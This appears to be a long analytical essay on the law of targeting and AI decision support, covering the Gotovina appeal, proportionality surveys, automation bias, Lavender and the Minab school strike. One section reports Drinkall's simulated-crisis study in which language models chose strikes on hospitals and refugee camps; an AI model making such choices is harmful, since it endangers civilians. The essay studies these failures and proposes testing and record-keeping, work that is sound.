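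In November 2012 the appeal judges held unanimously that the trial judges had derived the margin wrongly, according to the ICTY's *Judgement Summary*. The trial judges had not explained how they reached the figure. They had also applied it to all four towns, although Konings had testified that errors grow with distance, and the guns were about 19 kilometres from Benkovac and as much as 27 from Knin. For Obrovac they had made no finding about the type of gun or its distance from the town.

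Three of the five appeal judges thought that, without a reliable margin of error, every shell might have been aimed at a lawful target. They added that some shells in Knin might have been aimed at moving vehicles, since Serb tanks had driven past the UN compound and the artillery had hit a police car. They considered the remaining evidence too weak to prove unlawful shelling beyond reasonable doubt and quashed all the convictions. Gotovina's lawyers had argued that only 13 impacts would fall outside a 400-metre margin, and the prosecution had not rebutted this.

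Judge Carmel Agius, one of the two dissenters, pointed out that at least 900 projectiles had fallen all over Knin in a day and a half, with no finding of any resistance from the town. According to SENSE, the trial evidence showed that at least 50 landed between 300 and 700 metres from the nearest military target. The dissent shows how a badly derived number can damage a case that might have succeeded without it. The trial judges had interpreted the order and the witnesses' accounts in light of the 200-metre test, so little of their reasoning remained when the test failed.

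The case is a warning that any number used in a test of judgement has to come from evidence about the particular weapon, distance and conditions, just as a false-alarm rate measured at midday does not apply at dusk. The number should also not be the only criterion. The trial judges' rule treated a shell that landed 190 metres from a target as lawful and one that landed 210 metres away as unlawful, with no exceptions. Even with a perfectly derived margin, the rule could not have accounted for a tank that was not on the judges' list of targets.

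The ruling does not forbid error rates in verification. The judges were inferring what gunners had aimed at, years later and to the standard of a criminal conviction, whereas a commander has to decide in advance about one vehicle. In a footnote, the appeal judges declined to take a position on whether using weapons with particular ranges of error would be lawful.

Software that proposes or attacks targets needs a threshold, so numbers will be hard to avoid. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that programming these systems means turning qualitative judgements into quantitative ones, and that this will make the law's open terms more objective. A machine that holds fire below a set level of confidence can, in Sari's view, respect the presumption of civilian status, but someone still has to judge whether a reasonable commander would accept that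 level in the circumstances.

### Radars, trucks and people

A known error rate is most useful for verifying objects that are military by nature, such as warships, radars and rocket launchers. Their status is unlikely to change between launch and impact, and a sensor can often detect what makes them military. The Harpy breaks off its attack if the target radar stops transmitting. The ICRC notes that a weapon searching for the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship. For such targets, a fresh sensor reading from a system that had a low error rate when tested in similar conditions can amount to verification if no better check is feasible.

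The ICRC and Sari would still disagree about the farm district. The ICRC considers activating a weapon against troop carriers indiscriminate where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Sari would ask how well the weapon distinguishes the two. The system in the running example should fail on either view if it fires without a further check, since about ten of its 29 flags are civilian lorries. If engineers cut its false alarms to one lorry in the district, Sari's approach might allow the attack when nobody could recheck the target in time, but the ICRC would probably still object.

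Objects that are military by use, such as a truck carrying troops, need evidence of that use, which a low error rate in recognising trucks does not provide. A person or sensor has to observe the soldiers boarding and then track that truck. Testers could measure both steps. If a system is right 95% of the time about who boarded and tracks the right truck 95% of the time, and the two errors are unrelated, both steps will succeed about 90% of the time. That figure no longer applies once the truck has been out of sight long enough to change passengers. Objects that are military by purpose are even harder to verify, because their status depends on what the enemy intends to do with them, which no sensor can detect from a building's shape.

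When the target is a person, the legally relevant facts are often the hardest for a sensor to detect. A system might recognise uniforms and rifles almost perfectly, but a wounded soldier is still in uniform and may be lying beside a rifle. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender and one about to shoulder it can produce similar sensor data. A white flag is also ambiguous, since Belgium and France regard it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a wish to negotiate. A civilian's status can depend on motive. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a base to help the enemy is a lawful target during the theft, while one who steals them for personal gain is not.

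Testers would also struggle to produce a trustworthy error rate for such cases. They can record how often a system recognises an actor told to surrender, but not how it would treat every frightened or injured person it might meet. Sari allows that machines may one day verify human targets as well as the law requires. With the systems and tests described so far, an operator can use a flag on a person to decide where to look, but not to establish that the person is still fighting when the weapon arrives.

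## Whether proportionality can be scored

Suppose a patrol confirms that a covered vehicle is a rocket launcher, but the enemy has parked it between two blocks of flats. To apply the rule of proportionality, the commander has to estimate how much a strike would harm civilians, then decide whether that harm would be excessive compared with the advantage of destroying the launcher. Investigators can later check the estimate by finding out who died, but they can't check the decision this way because the law does not specify how many civilian deaths destroying a launcher would justify, and experts who have to name a number give very different answers.

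### Estimating civilian harm

Before a planned strike, US staff prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and their property. In simplified form, they choose a weapon and mark the area its blast and fragments could reach. They then use population tables to estimate how many people will be in the buildings there at the time of the strike, and multiply that number by the share likely to die.

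In an invented example, the blast would reach 400 square metres of the flats. At night, with five people per 100 square metres, 20 people would be inside that area, and if one in five died there would be four deaths. At midday, with one person per 100 square metres, the estimate falls to 0.8 deaths. A smaller warhead that reached half the floor space would halve both estimates. Software can compare every available weapon and hour in seconds, which helps a commander choose the method that endangers civilians least.

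The result of one strike is weak evidence about the quality of an estimate. A strike may kill nobody if the families happen to be out, or ten people if relatives are staying. Testers therefore need to compare estimated and actual deaths over many strikes. If staff estimated four deaths for each of 50 strikes, or 200 in total, a count of 320 would suggest that their method underestimates deaths. Investigators have to count the deaths on the ground, because a force that failed to notice civilians near a target, as happened at many of the sites the New York Times visited, may not notice their deaths either.

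The strikes a force carries out are also a biased sample. If commanders cancel every strike with an estimate above ten deaths, the remaining strikes will include some whose estimates were too low. Deaths can then exceed the estimates even if the method is right on average. Testers can reduce this problem by also checking cancelled strikes, for instance by finding out how many people were in the building at the planned hour.

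Estimates can also leave things out, such as secondary explosions and the lasting effects of a damaged water supply. Under the Protocol, deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects count together, so even this half of the rule requires a judgement about how much each matters.

### What the cut-off values were for

The US military also used these estimates to decide who could approve a strike. Each operation had a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, and a commander whose estimate reached it had to ask someone more senior. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, gives two values that became public. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the defence secretary or the president had to decide on any strike estimated to kill 30 or more civilians. In Afghanistan in 2008, the value for strikes in towns was reportedly 35. In some operations the value was zero. By 2018 the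 Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine.

A cut-off value is meant to determine who has to make the decision about a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. Killing 29 civilians to destroy one parked army lorry would have fallen below the Iraqi value, but it would almost certainly have been excessive. Killing 31 might have been lawful if the strike had prevented an attack on a city. Testers can mark whether software applies a cut-off value correctly, but even a perfect score would not show that it can judge whether a strike is lawful.

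### How far experts agree

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, European Journal of International Law, 2020) tested whether people apply the proportionality rule consistently. The researchers questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each participant read about two attacks, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small air base. The researchers told participants that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage, and to ignore injuries and damage to infrastructure.

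Participants who accepted the target as legitimate could answer that the attack was allowed only if it killed no civilians, that it was allowed with almost any number of civilian deaths, or that it was allowed up to a number of deaths that they filled in. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer. The table shows the numbers they filled in, taken from *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), a Hebrew report on the same experiment. The middle half leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.

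| Who answered | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half | Air base: median | Air base: middle half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| American public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

For the headquarters, a quarter of the officers would have accepted no more than 30 deaths, and another quarter would have accepted 200 or more. A few very large answers raised the officers' average to 11,448. Only 66 academics and 99 officers named a number for this target, so the figures describe a minority of each group.

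The researchers called a group reasonably consistent if the range of the middle half of its answers was no greater than the median answer. For the officers' answers about the headquarters, that range was 3.4 times the median. Officers with combat experience answered much like those without it. Nationality mattered more, with Israeli officers accepting fewer deaths than American ones, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. Even within a single nationality, neither the academics nor the officers met the standard for consistency.

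The experts understood the rule. Academics and officers mostly avoided the two extreme answers, and on average they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, which the public did not reliably do. But they disagreed about how many deaths were acceptable. As Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the institute, "Nobody can actually say what this number should be".

Short scenarios may exaggerate the disagreement. On Just Security, Blank, Corn and Jensen criticised a similar survey because its scenarios lacked context and it asked people to judge attacks by their outcomes instead of their expected results. The first criticism also applies to Statman's experiment. One officer may have pictured a headquarters directing an invasion, and another a half-empty office. The second applies less, because some participants judged an attack that had not yet happened, and whether it had happened made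 no statistically significant difference to the answers. A full military briefing might reduce the disagreement, but nobody has shown by how much.

### Disagreement that better information would not remove

In a reply printed with the Hebrew report, the law professor Mordechai Kremnitzer attributes the disagreement partly to the vagueness of the rule, partly to differing estimates of the target's military value, and partly to conflicting moral intuitions. A better briefing would mainly reduce the differences in those estimates.

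Later experiments support his point about moral intuitions. Petrova (2026), in *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war*, reports on six studies that Statman and two colleagues ran with thousands of people in Israel and the United States. In most of them, participants read about a country defending itself by striking an enemy headquarters in a populated area, and named the most civilian deaths they would accept. People on the political right accepted more deaths than people on the left, whether the enemy was real or fictional and whether participants imagined themselves as citizens of the attacking country or as neutral observers. Participants who were shown data about their own political group's views changed their beliefs about the group but kept their own answers. If officers differ in the same way, testers could shift a benchmark by changing the politics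 of the panel.

The law also leaves open how to compare the lives of soldiers and civilians. Bohrer and Osiel (2013), in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, ask whether a company may rescue a captured soldier from a house if an elderly couple inside will probably die in the crossfire. They describe three answers to the general problem.

| Who proposed it | How a state should treat its soldiers and foreign civilians |
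| --- | --- |
| Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin | Its soldiers' lives come before those of civilians outside its control |
| Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer | Foreign civilians' lives almost always come before those of its soldiers |
| David Luban | Soldiers' lives have value, but protecting them must generally give way to protecting civilians |

Bohrer and Osiel argue that each answer fits one level of military decision, from national strategy down to a single firefight. Before writing software to weigh lives, a programmer would have to choose one of these answers or accept Bohrer and Osiel's solution.

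*In Bello Proportionality* (2022), an article on the philosophical implications of the 2020 experiment, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests applying virtue ethics to the rule, which means judging conduct by the character of the person acting. A reviewer who accepted that approach would have even less use for a numerical benchmark.

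### Language models in a simulated war

Drinkall tested how three large language models choose targets: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, which newer models have since replaced. Each model ran 30 simulated crises, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In every run, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on objects with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian places, such as hospitals and refugee camps.

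| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian place | Average number of such strikes per run | Average strikes on dual-use objects per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Each run allowed up to 252 choices, so LLaMA picked a civilian place at least 1.4% of the time. However low that error rate looks, a commander who deliberately bombed a hospital could not excuse it by pointing to 70 lawful decisions. The difference between LLaMA and Gemini in average civilian strikes was statistically significant, but the models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes.

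Drinkall measured harm by giving each civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of deaths, the average from three real attacks. A bridge counted as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The average number of deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A reviewer who tested a model on a single question would miss this increase.

These scores come close to measuring distinction but do not measure proportionality. Drinkall did not score the military advantage of any strike, so the results cannot show whether a model weighed it against civilian deaths. He also assigned no death count to strikes on military targets, so the benchmark leaves out cases like the launcher between the flats. It counts a strike on a railway station as 30 deaths whether it happens at midnight or at rush hour.

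Drinkall acknowledges that a list in which half the actions are strikes may have encouraged attacks. No officers played the same scenarios, so the results show that the models differed from one another, but not that any did worse than people. A force could still use the method to reject a model, because a reviewer does not need a human baseline to fail software that proposes bombing a refugee camp in a simulation.

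### Judgement or a stated rule

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support systems may turn proportionality assessments into calculations and push aside the ethical and legal reasoning they require. She sees casualty cut-off values as part of the same trend, which AI extends by adding speed and scale. People's answers may also shift towards a number shown on the screen, an effect known as anchoring.

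Statman and colleagues tested this by telling some participants that the attack would kill 30 civilians before asking for their judgement. The number influenced academics and the public, but the researchers found no such effect among officers. This is somewhat reassuring, since officers make these decisions, but the result comes from a survey, and a commander under pressure who sees such numbers all day may react differently.

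Dorsey's concern about precautions is harder to answer. Suppose the cut-off is ten expected deaths and a night strike on the launcher is estimated to cause four. Staff who treat any estimate below ten as permission will fire that night. But if the launcher is out of rockets and cannot move, they could wait until midday, when the estimate falls to 0.8. Firing at night would then breach the duty to minimise harm, whether or not four deaths would be excessive. The commander should weigh only the harm that remains after every feasible precaution. Designers can help by having the software list less harmful options before it shows how an estimate compares with the cut-off.

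Supporters of a fixed rule can reply that officers' judgement is flawed too, because it varies from one officer to another. In the experiment, one officer might have stopped at 30 deaths where another accepted 200, so whether a family lived could depend on who was on duty. A stated rule would treat two neighbourhoods alike. Lawyers could debate it before anyone died, and investigators could check whether commanders had followed it.

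Kremnitzer would make the proportionality rule clearer without reducing it to a single figure. He proposes allowing an attack only if its realistic military advantage significantly outweighs the harm to civilians, which is stricter than the treaty's ban on excessive harm. Where possible, planners would express the advantage as lives saved. They would also ask whether they would accept the same attack if the enemy carried it out and their own civilians were harmed.

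Suppose destroying the launcher would save six soldiers and kill four civilians. If every life counts equally, the advantage is one and a half times the harm, but planners still have to decide whether that is enough to justify the strike. Margalit and Walzer would probably reject it, while Kasher and Yadlin might allow it. Writing down a rule forces a government to choose between such views openly, which is better than leaving the choice to each officer or hiding it in a model's training data. But a bad choice would affect every strike, and an enemy who learned that the limit was ten civilian deaths could keep eleven civilians beside each launcher.

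### Ten officers and one system

In an invented example, ten experienced officers receive the same briefing on one target and separately name the most civilian deaths they would accept after taking every feasible precaution. Their answers are 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10 and 20, so the median is 4. An AI decision system answers 9.

The manufacturer can correctly say that the system is within the human range, but so is every answer from 0 to 20, and adding one officer who answered 50 would let a much more permissive system pass. A critic can point out that the system would accept more deaths than eight of the ten officers and is further from the median than eight of them. The average is 5.6, but it would be 4 without the officer who answered 20, so a benchmark based on the average depends heavily on one person.

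The reviewer could instead ask how many officers would approve a strike with a given number of expected deaths.

| Expected civilian deaths | Officers who would approve, out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 9 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 |

Two officers support a strike expected to kill nine civilians. If the reviewer requires a majority of officers to agree, the limit is three expected civilian deaths. If eight officers must agree, the limit is two. The officers' answers don't determine which level of agreement to require, and neither does the law.

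Even a system set to the officers' median limit would not approve the same number of strikes as the officers. Suppose there are 100 similar targets, each with three expected deaths, and each of the ten officers decides on ten of them. Six officers would approve their strikes, so the force would attack 60 targets, with 180 expected deaths. A system with a limit of 4 would approve all 100 strikes, with 300 expected deaths. If each target had six expected deaths, the officers would approve 30 strikes and the system none.

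"Matching human judgement" therefore cannot be the benchmark for the final decision unless someone specifies which humans, what counts as a match and how many of them must agree. Reviewers can still set benchmarks for the work surrounding that decision.

Reviewers can score the system's casualty estimates and those of trained analysts against deaths counted on the ground. They can also test the system's reasoning for consistency without knowing how many civilian deaths would be proportionate. If they raise the expected deaths from four to eight and change nothing else, the system should not become more willing to attack. If they replace the launcher with a more important target, the number of deaths it accepts should not fall. Changing the order of the questions or the nationality of the civilians should not change its answers.

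A panel can also set an outer limit. Statman and colleagues found that experts do agree on extreme cases, where the harm is tiny or enormous compared with the military value. In the invented example, nine of the ten officers would reject any strike expected to kill more than ten civilians, so the system could refuse to recommend such a strike and send the case to a more senior commander. The system should not automatically approve strikes below that limit.

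Replying to the experiment, the law professor Amichai Cohen argues that the rule protects civilians mainly through the process it requires, not through a number. He notes that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone of breaching proportionality, the attackers had not taken every precaution, and that no conviction has rested on excessive harm alone. Article 57 already requires precautions. Cohen would also leave the decision to the person who knows most about its effects on civilians, and have the force investigate afterwards. A reviewer can test whether a system helps with each of these steps. For the launcher between the flats, the system should report that the estimate is four at night and 0.8 at midday, and leave the commander to explain in writing why the strike could not wait.

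## Judging a commander who relied on the system

In the most common use of AI in targeting, the system makes a recommendation and a person approves or rejects it. If an officer approves a recommendation and the strike kills a family, an investigator has to apply the reasonable commander test to someone who made part of the assessment and relied on software for the rest.

The law allows commanders to rely on others, and they have always depended on scouts, analysts and radar operators without repeating their work. But the judges in the Hostage case held that a general who receives inadequate reports has to demand better ones, and the same should apply when the reports come from software. Relying on a system's recommendation is reasonable if the force has tested the system on this kind of target in similar conditions, the commander knows how it tends to fail, no other information available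 to the commander contradicts the recommendation, and no further check is feasible.

These conditions matter more when the commander can see less. An officer relies on the software completely when approving a flag on a shape under a tarpaulin, but hardly at all when the flagged object is visibly a launcher with its tube raised.

### How readily people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias makes people more likely to overlook contradictory evidence, because they expect the machine to be right and look less hard for signs that it is wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this effect by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer, some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI, and all could change their answer.

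People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, so the results don't give an error rate for officers. But they suggest that a short introductory course could leave an operator more trusting of AI than no course would.

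More training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot available. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small and the doctors were not under fire, but they were professionals working in their own field, so they are a closer match for trained officers than the public is.

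Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that combined displays hide where the data came from, so operators approve recommendations instead of questioning the intelligence behind them. The defence analyst Peter Layton, whom The Cove cites, says that AI encourages action bias, a preference for acting over waiting, and tends to favour easier targets over harder ones.

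For these reasons, a test of the software alone cannot predict how many civilians its users will attack. Shoker and Dorsey want testers to evaluate the model, its data, the display, the operators, the chain of command and the tempo as one system. One way is to add vehicles that the testers know are civilian to an operator's queue without warning, and vary the time allowed. The table shows invented results for the running example, in which the system flags 19 launchers and 10 civilian lorries and a crew checks every flag.

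| Time to check each flag | Launchers the crew approves, out of 19 | Civilian lorries the crew approves, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten minutes | 18 | 1 |
| Ninety seconds | 18 | 4 |
| Twenty seconds | 19 | 8 |

The software's own false-alarm rate is 1% in every row. Even the most rushed crew attacks fewer lorries than the 20 that a crew without the system would have flagged, so the force could truthfully report that AI had reduced its mistakes. But if ten minutes were available, the crew in the last row could have avoided attacking seven of the eight lorries. An investigator should compare the rushed crew both with a crew that had no software and with the same crew given the time it could have had.

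### Ninety seconds to decide

In The Cove's scenario, the Australian commander has ninety seconds to act on an ally's 0.94 score. The allied intelligence cell spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements, but the commander has never met its members. The commander's legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, asks the allied cell an improvised question, and approves the strike. It goes as planned, and the commander thinks about it for the next six months.

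The good outcome doesn't show that the decision was reasonable, and the article itself calls the commander lucky to have invented the right procedure.

Nobody could learn enough about an unfamiliar system in ninety seconds. A reasonable commander would need to know several things before the shift began:

- where the ally tested the system, on what kinds of target, and what share of its flags were right;
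- how often targets with a score of about 0.94 have turned out to be real in places like this one;
- which civilian objects the system is known to confuse with targets;
- how old the records that feed it may be, and who is supposed to renew them;
- whose rules of engagement apply, and who can refuse a strike.

A commander who knows these things can use the ninety seconds on the target itself:

- What does the latest picture show, and when did the drone take it?
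- Would the evidence identify this as a lawful target if the software had not flagged it?
- Is this the version of the model that passed the tests?
- Has anyone seen something that does not fit?
- What would happen if we waited ten minutes?

Some of these come from The Cove's draft script for legal officers, which ends with the officer asking the commander, "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?" The article also suggests that operators tag recommendations based on data of unknown origin, and that a second officer approve strikes above a set risk level. These procedures would make careless approval harder, though crews can also recite a script without thinking. A force that adopts any of them should still test whether its crews catch planted errors.

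The last question in the list can change the legal answer. If the target will disappear or fire within ninety seconds, the commander has good reason to accept less certainty. If the time limit comes only from how fast headquarters wants to clear its list, a longer check was feasible. The ally had sixteen hours with this target, so the two forces could also have put an Australian officer in the intelligence cell from the start. An investigator would have to ask who set the time limit as well as what the commander did within it.

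### The dispute over Lavender

In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly spent much less time on checks, about twenty seconds for each name that the Lavender software listed. +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published this account in April 2024, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who claimed that the list held 37,000 people and that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

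The Israeli army acknowledges that Lavender exists and describes it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It maintains that its systems help analysts without replacing them. The army called the magazine's figures "baseless in fact", and no independent investigation has settled the dispute.

If the magazine's figures were right and the errors were spread evenly, about 3,700 people on the list did not belong there. Checking only whether each person was male, as the officers said they often did, would have caught almost none of these errors. At twenty seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would have taken about 6,200 hours, or about a month for twenty officers working ten-hour days. Urgent cases might not have allowed a month, but an armed force would struggle to argue that a longer check was impossible for the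 whole list.

Officers who knew about a 10% error rate and did not look further could hardly call a wrong strike a reasonable mistake. The list's error rate matters much less if the army is right that analysts used the database as one source among several and made their own assessment of each person. The Cove observes that the army's procedures were either inadequate or too poorly documented to withstand outside review. A log of how long each officer spent on each file, and what else they opened, would help greatly to show which.

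### What the commander knew and what the system stored

Software complicates the hindsight rule because a system may store a crucial fact that never appears on the commander's screen.

Suppose a drone filmed a farmer loading hay onto a lorry, and twenty minutes later the system flags the same lorry as a launcher, based only on the newest image. The earlier film is still on the server. If the commander could have scrolled back and had time to do it, the film was reasonably available and counts against the decision. If the display offered no way to reach it, the commander may have made a reasonable mistake. But the officials who bought and approved a system that gave no access to such evidence had a part in planning the attack, so their choices need examining too.

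If the system displays alerts for half of all targets, operators will learn to dismiss them, so the fact that an alert appeared won't show that anyone took it in. An investigator needs to know how often alerts appeared and what operators normally did about them.

Woodcock and Dorsey warn that as people and software interact in more complex ways, it becomes harder to trace what information was available and who ignored it. The Cove suggests that after each strike based on an AI recommendation, units should record the model, its score, the evidence used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data. Such a record would let an investigator reconstruct the decision.

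| Record to keep | What it lets an investigator establish |
| --- | --- |
| The screen as the commander saw it, with scores, images and warnings | What the commander knew |
| The data the system held about the target, with the date of each item | What the commander could have found out |
| The exact version and settings of the software | Whether the tested system made the recommendation, and whether it would do so again |
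| The times at which people opened, checked and approved the file | Whether anyone had time to verify the target |
| Rejected recommendations as well as approved ones | Whether operators were really choosing |
| The reason for the decision, written or spoken at the time | How the commander weighed the evidence |
| What investigators later found on the ground | Whether the identification was right, and how often others like it were |

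Forces often neglect rejected recommendations because no strike followed, but these help show whether an operator was checking the system's output. If 66% of a system's flags are right, the chance that twenty in a row are all right is about one in 4,000. An operator who approved twenty in a row was almost certainly not checking them properly, even if every file is signed.

The force should keep a working copy of the software, since engineers may have replaced the model by the time an inquiry starts. It should also store the records where the people under investigation cannot alter them. A force can anticipate gaps in the evidence, such as the missing video of the Mosul strike that Hathaway and Khan examined, so a system that cannot save its recommendations should fail a weapons review.

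### One mistake or 130

An honest commander with a good system will still sometimes be wrong. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. If 1% of those were misidentified, a rate assumed only for illustration, about 130 strikes hit the wrong thing, or between three and four a day.

Each commander could reasonably have been 99% certain of each target. But if the errors are unrelated, a headquarters that orders 342 strikes in a day has about a 97% chance of ordering at least one mistaken strike. The general who runs the campaign can therefore expect a mistake that surprises the officer who approved the strike.

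Predictable errors alone can't make the campaign unlawful. Human analysts also make mistakes, so a rule that forbade any attack plan expected to contain errors would forbid nearly every large campaign. Proportionality doesn't neatly cover the problem either, because it deals with civilian harm expected from an attack on a military target, and these 130 strikes would have no military target.

The duty to take precautions fits better, because Article 57 applies to people who plan attacks as well as those who carry them out. It also requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations. A general who expects 130 wrong strikes therefore has to ask which feasible measures would reduce that number. The answer depends on whether the errors are random or concentrated in a group that someone could have identified.

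Suppose that 1,000 of the 13,000 targets rest on files that nobody has reviewed for years, and that 10% of these are wrong. The other 12,000 have recent files, with an error rate of 0.25%. The old files produce 100 wrong strikes and the recent ones 30, so the overall rate is still 1%. At an hour a file, fifty analysts working ten-hour days could recheck the 1,000 old files in two days. A headquarters that knows about the old files and skips the check can't treat the 100 errors as unavoidable in a large campaign. It didn't know which files were wrong, but the check would have found most of them.

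The 30 errors among the recent files, by contrast, may each be a reasonable mistake if further checks would reveal little. In that case, whether the state owes reparation for them depends on the unresolved dispute about mistakes of fact. The distinction also matters to a prosecutor trying to prove recklessness. Ordering strikes from a specific set of files without checking them, knowing that one in ten is wrong, is much stronger evidence against a particular officer than knowing that one strike in a hundred somewhere in the campaign will go wrong, which is weak evidence.

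Woodcock and Dorsey fear that a high tempo will change what counts as reasonable. If every force approves targets in seconds, lawyers may come to see that speed as normal and accept more civilian deaths as accidents. They cite reports that US forces struck about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by xAI's chatbot Grok, and that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour.

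The reported pace of 52 targets an hour did not by itself rule out proper checks, because nine officers working at any one time could give each target ten minutes. The same check at 1,000 targets an hour would need about 167 officers. A force that increases the number of targets without adding people has chosen to check less, and it should not be able to rely on the resulting lack of time as if the enemy had imposed it.

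### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, though a separate UN communication in July cited at least 168 deaths.

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis written in the weeks after the strike, recounts that the building had belonged to the base until sometime between 2013 and 2016. Then a fence went up, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared in the yard. The walls were blue and pink, and the school had had an online presence for years. Commercial satellite images showed the change. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reportedly still listed the building as military,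 and officers at US Central Command used that entry to prepare the strike without comparing it with recent images.

The evidence that US forces were responsible is strong. Munitions experts judged the missile fragments consistent with an American Tomahawk, and a geolocated video showed a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring base the same day. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike, and reporters learned that a preliminary US inquiry had reached a similar conclusion.

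The US government does not appear to have published its own findings by early December. President Trump first blamed Iran and said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the government had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike. On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Defense Secretary Hegseth for a release date. Ten days later the Pentagon had not announced one, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

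AI's part in the strike is therefore known only through leaks and interviews. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that House Democrats had asked on 12 March whether Maven identified the school as a target. Early official comments suggested that AI was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gave the same account and added that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new images.

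Later reports described a role for the software but did not contradict this. According to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, sources said Maven included the site among its recommendations for the first day, while military records still labelled it a Revolutionary Guard facility. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Retired General David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision.

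Two further reports concern what the force already knew. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a note that nobody saw, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, which blames systems that did not share information. CNN's sources, however, said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports.

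A former DIA analyst, interviewed in a Sky documentary that Woodcock and Dorsey discuss, said the problem went well beyond one file. Internal rules required analysts to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but many files went unreviewed for longer, and managers accepted this despite warnings. If that is true, the old files resemble the 1,000 targets in the earlier example, a group the force knew to be less reliable.

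The case also shows a weakness in accuracy tests. If testers had checked Maven's answers against the DIA's records, they would have marked it correct for identifying the school as military. Only a recent image or a person in Minab could have revealed the error. A benchmark for a system that draws on old files therefore has to test the files as well as the algorithm, for example by checking a random sample of them against current images.

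Lawyers disagree about how serious the breach was. The UN mission concluded in September that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It held that the failure to update the files and confirm the target went beyond negligence, because US forces had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (quoted in Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission's standard of proof, reasonable grounds to believe, is much lower than a criminal court's.

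Critics soon questioned the reasoning, including Opinio Juris in *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026). Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have done more to make its case convincing. The main difficulty is that failing to update a file doesn't prove that the person who ordered the strike knew the file was dangerous.

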